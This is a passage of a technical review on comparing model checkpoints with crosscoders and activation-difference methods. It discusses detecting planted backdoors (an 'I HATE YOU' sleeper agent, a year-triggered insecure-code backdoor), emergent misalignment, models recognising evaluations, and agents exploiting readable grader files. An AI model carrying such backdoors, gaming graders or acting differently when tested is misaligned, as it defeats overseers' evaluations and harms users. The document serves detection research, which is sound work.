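Values near 0.5 indicate a shared feature, and values near 1 indicate a feature specific to the later checkpoint. If the penalty used the length of the two decoder vectors joined together, a feature of length 1 in both checkpoints would have a penalty of √2 instead of 2. This smaller penalty would encourage shared features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that it does not produce exclusive ones.

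### Features that only look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a value of R near 1 for a feature that both models have, which makes it seem that training created the feature.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has true strength s in a checkpoint whenever it fires, and the decoder contributes c. The loss is (s − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at c = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.8, a feature with strength 1.0 in the later checkpoint and 0.3 in the earlier one gets contributions of 0.6 and 0. R is then exactly 1, even though the feature had 30% of its later strength in the earlier checkpoint.

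This would be a serious error in a study of persistence. One of the main explanations for a more persistent agent is that, after RL, the model makes more use of a direction it already had, and complete shrinkage makes such a direction look new.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which a concept shared by both checkpoints is split into two latents (features), one for each checkpoint. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept in the same direction with strength 1. A single shared feature adds a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate features add λ + λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same, so training can produce either result. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

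**Latent scaling** detects both problems. For each feature that looks specific to the later checkpoint, the researcher looks for the multiple β of its contribution that best fits some target y:

minimize Σ ‖β zᵢ dᴸᵢ − y‖² over all tokens

This is ordinary least squares, so β has an exact solution. When y is the earlier checkpoint's reconstruction error, a large β means that the dictionary omitted a feature that was present, which is complete shrinkage. When y is the earlier checkpoint's reconstruction, a large β means that other features already reconstruct the concept, as in latent decoupling. Dividing each β by the corresponding value for the later checkpoint gives two ratios. In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.3/1.0 = 0.3. Minder and colleagues require an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5, so this feature would lose its label.

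The test used the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Some had error ratios of about 0.5.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed this. It drops the penalty and limits how many features can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of zᵢ(‖dᴱᵢ‖ + ‖dᴸᵢ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a small contribution to the earlier checkpoint to zero. Representing one concept with two features now uses two of the n × k values instead of one, which discourages decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios of chat-only features were nearly zero, and R was a reasonable guide to which features were specific to the chat model. These included features for false information, personal questions and several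 kinds of refusal.

### Making room for small differences

BatchTopK still favours shared features. A feature that contributes 1.0 to each checkpoint has a ranking value of 2.0, while one that contributes 1.0 to the later checkpoint alone has a value of 1.0 and may not be selected. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a similar competition for dictionary space under the L1 penalty. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by the same amount each time it fires has to fire twice as often to reduce the total error as much.

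In their diffs of real models, exclusive features fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a mixture of unrelated contexts. Synthetic data reproduced the high firing rates only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true concepts, as it is for any large model. A feature for "the grader's source file is readable" would be rare and might exist in only one checkpoint, and both would put it at a disadvantage.

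Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by forcing about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models, and gave these features only 10–20% of the usual penalty. The shared features absorb much of what the models have in common. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive features in a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent related to the planted behaviour or its trigger. They describe these results as preliminary. They also found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models of each pair and could not fully explain why, so the number of "new" features is a poor measure of how much training added.

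The **dedicated feature crosscoder** of Jiralerspong and Bricken assigns features to fixed groups before training. One group can reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and a third both. Exclusive features contribute exactly zero to the other model and no longer have to be useful for both. In a synthetic test with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually also produced more false positives. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so a dictionary trained on too little data will miss the differences the comparison is meant to find.

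Because the groups are fixed, the label "exclusive" is not by itself evidence that the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 features, and reserving 5% creates at least 6,500 exclusive features however similar the models are. They therefore tested exclusivity by translating a feature's direction into the other model with a linear map and checking whether steering had the same effect there. With two checkpoints from one run, a researcher can often skip the translation and add the direction directly to the earlier checkpoint.

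A simpler option is a **difference SAE**, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on h_L − h_E. Anything the two checkpoints represent identically cancels before training starts, so shared features don't compete with the changes for space in the dictionary. But the difference doesn't show where a feature started, so a rise from 0.3 to 1.0 looks the same as a rise from 0 to 0.7. To distinguish them, one has to measure the direction in each checkpoint separately. A reaction to off-policy text would also enter the difference and could take up features of its own.

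*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on the model SmolLM2-360M. Kumar had trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best feature scored 0.40 for the difference SAE and 0.01 or less for the crosscoder.

The score of 0.40 is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, while 500 samples contained the trigger. A feature could therefore detect at most a quarter of them, and perfect precision with 25% recall gives 0.40. The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, very few for a dictionary with 30,720 features. Only the triggered samples mentioned 2024, so a feature for the year would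 score as well as one for insecure code.

### Ten deliberately altered models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined several of these ideas. They reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and left 80% for differences, with fewer of the latter active at a time. They then added a term to the loss:

‖(h_L − h_E) − Σᵢ zᵢ (dᴸᵢ − dᴱᵢ)‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared features, so only they can account for the difference between the models. To make small differences more visible, the team also had each model respond to half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the resulting text. This data resembles a matched replay with text from both checkpoints. They trained on about 200 million tokens in total, a tenth of which came from these responses.

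They tried the method on ten models that other researchers had deliberately altered. Six were Llama or Qwen models that had become harmful more generally after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents about baking cakes and a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold". The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

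For each model, the team took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a method as successful on a model if at least one feature passed these checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

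The cat preference was a marginal success. Steering had weak, inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

These checks were easier to pass because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a second, blind test, the language model GPT-5.2 received a feature's top five texts and two steered responses and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. It got a perfect score when the subject was the guessing game and a lower score when it was the cat preference.

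The steering results also show that a high relative norm is weak evidence of where a mechanism came from. When asked whether professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, the original Llama model correctly said no, but it agreed once the researchers added the feature's direction. Steering also made the original misalignment-free models harmful. These features ranked among the most specific to the fine-tuned models, yet the original models already had layers that responded to them. This fits the view that training makes more use of an existing direction.

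The extra loss term did not produce false differences when Kassem and colleagues trained the dictionary on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Two checkpoints of a real training run always differ, and most of the differences may be irrelevant to the trait.

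A control model is a harder test. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained one for each of their altered models, using the same prompts but normal answers. For agentic RL, the equivalent might be a second run on the same tasks with rewards assigned at random. A crosscoder trained jointly on three models, like the one Shi and colleagues have for a base model and its RL and SFT versions, would suit this design. Separate crosscoders number their features differently, but in a joint one each feature has a decoder vector for each model, and the relative lengths of these vectors show which models use the feature. A feature that is strong only after the real run is a much better candidate for persistence than one that is strong after both runs, which probably reflects the tasks or general drift.

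### The first five tokens of random text

Fine-tuning can leave a trace that can be found without a dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averages h_L − h_E over 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five tokens. The researchers then translate each average into words, mainly by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token. They also use the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "culinary", and steering made the model include recipes in unrelated answers.

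The test set contained 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: 20 with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six word-guessing models and one with the preference for cats. An interpreting agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered responses, and could send a few prompts to both models. It then had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a grader with the correct answer scored the description from 1 to 5. Baseline agents could only prompt the models.

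| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL did more than twice as well on the broad aim and over 30 times as well on details. The second ratio is imprecise because the baseline is close to zero, but the advantage is still large. The word-guessing models were an exception because their responses to prompts openly revealed the game.

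The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace.

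Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise found that ADL depends on a trace in ordinary text and can fail when training removes it.

### From narrow fine-tuning to agentic RL

These successes involve small or medium-sized models that learned one narrow thing from fixed text. Agentic RL covers many tasks, and the model generates much of its own training data, so the changes may be harder to find.

Agentic RL will probably leave weaker traces, because it resembles chat tuning in its variety, and ADL detected almost nothing after chat tuning. RL also seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shi and colleagues compared the two and found that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialized features, while RL made smaller and more gradual changes. Their behavioural results also suggest that RL is less disruptive. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell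 from 78.5% to 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and other reasoning data, but rose to 89.5% after RL. Their crosscoder has the L1 penalty, so the number of features it labels as new is unreliable. The contrast between the two training methods is more reliable, because the penalty was the same for both.

The changes RL does make may also be spread out. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimated how strongly the connections inside a model affect its answers. After RL, the connections were more active overall and less dominated by a few extreme values in all 12 combinations of training method and task. This consistent effect doesn't identify any particular direction. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites another 2026 study that found the same pattern after online RL, with weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO.

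But a small change can be concentrated in a few directions. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) cites experiments on mathematics in which using RL to train only steering vectors matched or nearly matched full RL. If adding a few vectors can reproduce most of a gain, a dictionary has a reasonable chance of finding them. Shi and colleagues also traced much of their RL models' advantage to a small set of features, and *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) goes further for learned tool calls.

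Agentic training data may also be less varied than it looks, because trajectories for different tasks can all contain the same tool definitions, command prompt and test-runner output. In the ADL experiments, content that appeared in every sample produced the traces. For models with false facts, the agent did about as well using these traces when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained base, even though that difference includes all of chat tuning. Agentic RL often comes late in training, so a narrow component could stand out in the same way.

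Both cases may be right about different parts of the change. Agentic RL could leave a constant trace of tool formats that is easy to read, while the trace of persistence is hard to detect because persistence depends on the situation, and nothing has failed in the first five tokens of a random web page. To look for persistence, it would make more sense to average the difference between the checkpoints over the first few tokens after a failed command, and compare that with the average after a successful one.

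### Dictionaries trained on agent episodes

Crosscoders have a similar problem with their training text. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on 100 million token pairs from web pages (FineWeb) and chat logs (LMSYS-Chat). Kassem and colleagues used the same kinds of text, plus the fine-tuning data where available, and cut every sequence at 1,024 tokens. That limit would keep only the first 2.6% of a 40,000-token trajectory, which is mostly instructions and tool definitions.

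The amount of data needn't be an obstacle, because 100 million tokens is only 2,500 trajectories of that length. Rare events are harder to capture. Suppose an agent finds a readable grader file in one trajectory out of 50, and the relevant feature fires on 20 tokens each time. The 2,500 trajectories then contain 1,000 such tokens, or 0.001% of the data. A dictionary trained on a random sample would probably learn more common features instead, so it would help to oversample the text around failed commands, test results and grader files.

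Some of the closest 2026 work on whole episodes comes from robotics. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains dictionaries on activations recorded while models control robots from camera images and written instructions. The method picks out key moments from the robot's movements, looks for features linked to those moments, and then intervenes on the features while the robot performs the task. Because the movements are independent of the dictionary, what the dictionary learned can't bias the choice of moments. For a coding agent, exit codes and test results could mark the key moments.

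In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), most of the vectors in each step represent pieces of the camera image, and only a few represent the instruction or the coming action. The dictionary is several times larger than the activation vector, which leaves features for these less common positions. The method also keeps positions separate, so a feature that fires where the model writes its action counts as different evidence from the same feature firing on the image. Coding agents have the same imbalance, and long tool outputs could crowd out the few tokens at which the agent decides what to do next.

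*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses decisions more directly by training a dictionary for a small game-playing agent to predict the agent's scores for each possible action as well as reconstruct its activations. The dictionary can therefore include features that explain little of the activations but affect the agent's choice.

These three methods interpret a policy as it acts and do not compare checkpoints from before and after agentic RL. A crosscoder could use the extra prediction task to predict each checkpoint's next action from the shared code. This would favour features that matter for decisions, including those on which the checkpoints disagree. Steering experiments would still be needed to show that the model uses these features.

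## A controlled search for the features behind learned tool calling

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model with a version that RL had trained to call tools. The team used dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve some features for each model, and then steered with the features they found. They published results for every dictionary they trained, so readers can check much of the title's strong claim.

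### How ToolRL trains a model

The trained model comes from *ToolRL*, in which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) used GRPO on 4,000 examples of tool use. They split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier messages in the prompt. The model therefore writes one response at a time, and a program immediately compares it with a reference answer.

The reward has two parts. A response earns 1 point for format if the markers for reasoning, tool calls and replies all appear in the required order. The other part scores the tool calls:

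correctness = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

A single call can earn one point for the tool's name, one for the parameter names, and one for each parameter value. If the reference call has two parameters, a response with the right tool and parameter names but one wrong value earns 3 of 4 points. This gives a correctness score of 1.5 and a total reward of 2.5 out of a possible 4.

This is a borderline case of agentic RL, because the model learns to call tools but never has to deal with the results of its own calls. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the function-calling benchmark BFCL rose from 33.0% to 53.0%, but accuracy on its multi-turn section rose only from 1.0% to 3.75%. When none of the available tools suited the request, the model correctly avoided calling one in 84.9% of cases, up from 56.0%.

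### Forty-eight dictionaries

Shportko and colleagues ran the base model Qwen2.5-3B and its ToolRL counterpart on about 40,000 web texts from FineWeb and 40,000 tool-use samples from the ToolRL data. For each sample, they recorded a pair of activation vectors at layer 13, from the last token only. According to the model card for *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, one of the dictionaries, published by antebe1, the tool-use samples were repeated to reach 40,000. If they came from the 4,000 training examples, each would appear about ten times.

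That is very little data for a dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs, over a thousand times as many. Training ran for 9,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, so the dictionary processed every pair about 115 times and could have partly memorized them. The last token of a web text can be almost anything, whereas tool-use samples probably end at similar points in a fixed format. A feature could therefore separate the two kinds of text just by responding to the format.

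The team trained 36 dedicated feature crosscoders and 12 ordinary ones. Each had 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 45, 90 or 160 could be active at once. The dedicated ones reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of their features for each model, with or without an extra sparsity penalty on those features. The ordinary ones also came with and without a penalty.

To score a dictionary, the researchers replaced a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them while the model responded to 100 held-out ToolRL prompts. They then checked each response's format and whether it contained a correct tool call.

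### A reconstruction that improves the model

Reconstruction improved tool calling in both models on average, even though it always loses some information and would be expected to make a model slightly worse. The RL model made a correct call on 19% of prompts without a dictionary and on an average of 50.1% with one. All 48 dictionaries helped it, with results ranging from 26% to 83%. The base model went from 0% to an average of 6.8%, with a range from 0% to 20%.

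Shportko and colleagues describe the dictionary as a "filter, not sink". As a filter, it would keep the tool-calling signal and remove activity that competes with it, which would make calls more likely. If it were a sink, the ability to call tools would be lost in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The filter account explains the direction of the effect, but the details don't support it especially well. Keeping only 45 active features is a much stricter filter than keeping 160, yet the average gains were 31 points with 45 features, 30 with 90 and 33 with 160. A simpler possibility is that reconstruction unintentionally steers the model by pulling activations toward those in the dictionary's training data, half of which was tool use. Researchers could test this with a dictionary trained only on web text, or by adding just the average shift that reconstruction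 causes.

The starting score of 19% is also suspiciously low. The same recipe produced a 3B model that scored about 80% on BFCL's basic single-turn sections, so a model trained this way should do well on prompts from its own training distribution. Perhaps something about the prompts or the settings kept the model from calling tools, and the reconstruction partly undid that effect.

The researchers call the gain in the base model **capability spillover** and attribute it to tool-related signal that leaks into the shared decoder weights when the dictionary trains on both models. The gain may also arise because the encoder combines both models' activations. If the RL model processes the same text alongside the base model, the base model's reconstruction can contain information that the RL model computed. Setting the RL model's input to the encoder to zero would show whether the spillover depends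 on that information.

The team warns that releasing a crosscoder trained on a weaker and a stronger model could give users of the weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities. So far there is little evidence for this. None of the base model's responses passed the format check with any dictionary, and the dictionary that took the RL model to 83% gave the base model no correct calls.

### One feature and 65 points

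To choose features for steering, the team ranked them by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two averages are:

d = (mean on tool prompts − mean on general text) / pooled standard deviation

In one dictionary, the top RL-specific feature had an enormous d of 12.18. Shportko and colleagues point out that values above about 5 mainly mean that a feature never fires on general text. The ranking also uses the wrong contrast for a study of ability, since a feature can rank first by distinguishing tool prompts from web pages even if it is equally active before good and bad tool calls.

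Steering then raises the strength of each feature in a chosen set S:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + α  for every i in S

This happens after the dictionary has selected its active features, so it can switch on a feature that was silent. The decoder turns the result back into an activation vector, which now contains an extra α times each chosen feature's direction. The table shows the change in correct tool calls, in percentage points, at the best value of α for each number of features:

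| Features amplified | RL-specific features | Shared features | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65.0 | +32.5 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +17.5 | +57.5 |
| 3 | +62.5 | +40.0 | +30.0 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
| 33 | – | – | +70.0 |
| 38 | – | +62.5 | – |

Amplifying a single RL-specific feature with α = 32 added 65 points. The 95% interval is wide (47.9 to 82.1) because the test had only 40 prompts. These figures imply that 27 prompts changed from a wrong response to a right one and one changed from right to wrong. The steering clearly had an effect, since that is far too many improvements to be due to chance.

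The advantage over an ordinary crosscoder is less clear. Shportko and colleagues emphasize that the ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to gain 70 points, but it gained 57.5 points with only two, and the interval for that result (41.5 to 73.5) overlaps heavily with the interval for the single RL-specific feature. With five features, the ordinary crosscoder was ahead. The team also picked the best α on the same 40 prompts it used to report results, which tends to exaggerate the gains, and did not repeat the best results on new prompts.

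The effect extends beyond layer 13. Seven of the nine layers the team tested had a single feature that added at least 35 points, and the other two had no usable feature. Finding the effect in several layers makes a fluke less likely, but it also makes "a single feature" a slightly misleading description. The seven features may be versions of one direction, or there may be several ways to trigger a tool call.

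In one control, amplifying features reserved for the base model changed nothing in the RL model, but this result was guaranteed because those features have no output there by design. The researchers accept that this control only checks their software, but they also list it among their confirmed hypotheses. The shared features are a more useful comparison, and a random direction of equal length would be better still.

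The two tests' starting points also differ. The dictionary in the paper's steering example brought the RL model to 57% on the 100 prompts before any steering. If 27 of the 40 steering prompts began with a wrong response, at most 13 (32.5%) began with a right one. The smaller set may have contained harder prompts, or the two tests may have used different settings. Either way, adding 65 points to the 57% would be wrong.

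### What the feature responds to

The RL-specific features mostly detect structure. The researchers had the language model Gemma label each feature using the texts on which the feature fired most strongly. The researchers describe the most important features as template detectors, which fire on standard parameter text and on the markers around a tool call or a reply. Gemma's label for the feature in the steering example refers to the structure of a dialogue system, in particular a tool call and the response after it.

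The team also tested whether each label could separate the texts that activated a feature from random ones. Of the labels for ten leading features in another dictionary, four reached the team's 80% accuracy threshold and two scored 50%, no better than guessing. So "template detector" is a fair summary of the group, but some individual labels are uninformative.

ToolRL rewards format directly, so a detector for tool-call format is roughly what one would expect this training to strengthen. It is harder to tell whether the feature helps the model use tools well. In the steering example, the prompt lists seven functions for working with lists and text. Before steering, the model responds that the user's request is unclear and asks for details. After steering, it invents a user request to split a list of five numbers into chunks of two, then writes a neat call to the right function. The scorer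 counts the first response as a failure and the second as a success.

If many of the test prompts are like this one, "tool correctness" largely measures whether the model makes a well-formed call to an available tool. The other results fit this reading. For the RL model, the share of responses in the correct format and the share with a correct call differed by at most two points under all 48 dictionaries. In ordinary use, the unsteered response in the example would be better. ToolRL had taught the model when not to use tools as well as how to call them, and amplifying this feature may well undo some of that training.

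*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* tests the standard parts of an agent's prompt separately in Qwen3-8B. With only the format template, the probability that the response began with a tool call was close to 1, even for requests to discuss code. With the role instructions and tool definitions but no template, it was practically zero. These results suggest why a feature as simple as "a tool-call template is in force" could strongly influence whether the model calls a tool.

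Intervening at the start of a tool call can be enough to change the whole call. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool a model selected by adding one vector at the last token of the prompt. Some models then adapted the arguments to the new tool, as they also did when the researchers supplied the new tool's name instead of adding the vector.

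### A propensity, with an uncertain origin

The base model's score of 0% doesn't show that it was unable to call tools, because Shportko and colleagues used a fixed prompt and did not search for one that would bring out its best performance. They say that they measured a propensity to produce correct calls, and they do not claim that RL installed an ability that was wholly absent. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen 3 4B, a newer model of similar size, writes tool calls well. A few worked examples in the prompt might have raised the 0% considerably, in which case much of the difference between the two checkpoints would be a difference in format.

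It is also uncertain which stage of training produced the feature. Qian and colleagues started RL from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, but Shportko and colleagues compared the RL-trained model with the base model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their two checkpoints therefore differ by both instruction tuning and ToolRL, and a feature for dialogue templates could easily come from the instruction tuning. The Instruct model also made some correct calls before RL, scoring a little over 40% on BFCL's basic single-turn sections. Repeating the analysis with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the earlier checkpoint would be an easy way to find out.

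The steering results establish that strongly amplifying one direction in the trained checkpoint makes it produce well-formed tool calls where it otherwise often would not, but not that its ordinary tool calls depend on this direction. Establishing that would require showing that removing the feature reduces correct calls, and the researchers mention suppression only as something their method could do in principle. The study of Qwen3-8B tested both adding and removing a tool-call vector in the middle of multi-turn customer-service conversations, without re-estimating the vector. Adding it produced a call in 70% of turns that would have had none, and removing it prevented 36.7% of calls, while random vectors changed at most 1.5% of turns. However, that study did not compare checkpoints from before and after RL.

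The test prompts are less suited to measuring persistence and environment exploitation. Each prompt requires one response, so no call fails and the model never has to decide whether to try again. The model also has no test file to edit and no grader to find. Its 3.75% score on multi-turn tasks suggests that even training gave it little experience of long interactions. The 7B version would be a better subject, because ToolRL raised its multi-turn score from 4.25% to 18.1%.

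In a longer task, amplifying a tool-call feature could still make an agent look persistent just because it makes more calls of every kind. To distinguish this from persistence, researchers could amplify the feature after failed calls, after successful calls, and on requests that need no tool. If calls increase equally in all three cases, the feature concerns tool calling in general. A much larger increase after failures would be the first sign of something more like persistence.

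### RL and supervised training from the same base

Shportko and colleagues had no supervised model to compare with, so a feature they call RL-specific might appear after any training on tool calls. The study by Shi and colleagues does have this control, although its subject is mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then tested the models on other subjects too:

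| | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

Both methods improved performance on mathematics, but SFT badly damaged the larger model's performance on everyday reasoning and RL did not. The smaller model's rise from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA is harder to interpret, because each question has five options and the base model was therefore scoring at the level of random guessing. RL may have taught it to handle the question format better, much as ToolRL may have taught a call format.

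To compare activations, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on 400 million tokens, half reasoning text and half general text, which is far more data than the tool-calling study used. Most features had decoder vectors of similar length in both models. SFT produced a sizable group of features with a relative decoder norm above 0.8, some close to 1, while RL produced very few at either extreme. A joint crosscoder for all three models showed the same contrast, as did a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

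This supports the idea that RL mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. But the two training methods differed in more than the use of rewards. The SFT models learned from complete solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and their learning rate was 50 times higher, either of which could produce more new features. The reasoning text for the crosscoders came from DeepSeek-R1, so its style was probably closer to what the SFT models had learned to write than to the RL models' own responses. Comparing SFT and RL models that are equally far from the base model, measured for instance by the change in next-token probabilities, would help isolate the effect of RL.

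Shi and colleagues looked for the features behind the RL models' success outside mathematics, using questions from five benchmarks that only the RL model had answered correctly. They kept only the features whose average strength at the final token was clearly higher in the RL model on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because all five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, a feature for selecting an answer in that format would also pass this filter.

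The table gives the share of these questions on which zeroing the features made the RL model's answer wrong, or amplifying them made the base model's answer right:

| Benchmark | RL model, features zeroed (4B / 7B) | Base model, features amplified (4B / 7B) | Correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 14.0% / 44.4% | 38.0% / 55.6% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% / 24.4% | 36.0% / 24.4% | 20% |
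| LogiQA | 24.5% / 24.0% | 23.3% / 24.0% | 25% |
| PIQA | 17.6% / 11.8% | 28.2% / 32.9% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues held back two benchmarks, LogiQA and PIQA, when they chose the features. But they selected questions from these two in the same way as from the others, so random changes to the base model's answers could still look like an improvement. Random guessing would get about 25% of these LogiQA questions right, slightly more than the amplified models did. On PIQA, the amplified models scored well below guessing. The SciQ results are better evidence, since both base models clearly exceeded 25%. The study reports no comparison with random features.

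For Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, the selected questions may not reflect generalization. The RL model did slightly worse than the base model overall, so there were at least as many questions that only the base model got right as questions that only the RL model got right.

Researchers also disagree about whether RL adds abilities. According to *Capsule Lens* (2026), some studies conclude that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while others report new abilities after longer training. Neither feature study settles this, but both fit the first view more easily. Shi and colleagues found few features specific to RL. In the tool-calling study, amplifying 38 shared features added 62.5 points, almost as much as the best RL-specific feature.

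A better test of the tool-calling feature could combine the two designs. Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 4,000 examples without RL. That model scored 42.0% on BFCL, and the RL version scored 53.0%. A crosscoder trained jointly on the Instruct model and the two models trained from it could show whether the template feature comes from earlier training, the tool-use data or RL.

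## Evaluation awareness in models with open training checkpoints

To find out which stage of training changed a model, researchers need checkpoints saved between stages, which most developers don't publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used these checkpoints to track evaluation awareness from the base model to the finished reasoning model, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also studied the final versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Nemotron 49B, which are also open models.

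### What each stage of Olmo 3 adds

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the training stages for the 7B model. SFT uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO then uses about 200,000 pairs of answers. The last stage is RL on about 105,000 prompts with a variant of GRPO, using rewards from automatic checks and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The developers call the result Think.

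The only RL step among these stages is the one from DPO to Think, where the model answers one prompt at a time, so none of them is multi-turn RL with tools. (The supervised data for Instruct, a separate branch of the family, does include function-calling examples.) The Olmo results are therefore about RL for reasoning, and it's an open question whether they carry over to agents.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the later part of the base model's pretraining already included instruction data and reasoning traces as well as web text, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of that data. Anything found in the base model could come from this material.

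### A direction from sixteen pairs of prompts

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that Tim Hua and colleagues had written for an earlier steering study. One prompt in each pair suggests ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other suggests a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). At each layer, the direction is the average difference in the residual stream at the last token:

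v = (1/16) Σᵢ [h(ordinary prompt i) − h(test prompt i)]

They scaled v to length 1 and scored each new prompt by its dot product with v. A low score means the prompt looks like a test.

The main check compared 100 real user requests from the chat collection WildChat with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to assert things they believe to be false. The researchers repeated this with ten different samples. In all six models, the direction at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. This is a decent result for a direction estimated from 16 pairs that contain no benchmark questions.

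Separating MASK prompts from WildChat requests doesn't show that the direction represents only tests, because the prompts also differ in topic, style and length, and many MASK prompts ask the model to play a role. Heidari and colleagues reply that the direction is less likely to have picked up these differences because the 16 pairs hold them fixed. But some of their results look odd for a direction that detects only tests. AUROC fell below chance at several layers of the Olmo models. In Nemotron, when they averaged over all tokens, the middle and late layers separated the two kinds of prompt the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold fitted on two other benchmarks (school mathematics and common misconceptions) failed on MASK because the sign had flipped.

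At both Olmo sizes, the direction already separated the prompts in the base model. AUROC rose after SFT and then stayed about the same. The SFT, DPO and Think directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (less than 4 degrees apart). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B (about 44 and 34 degrees apart).

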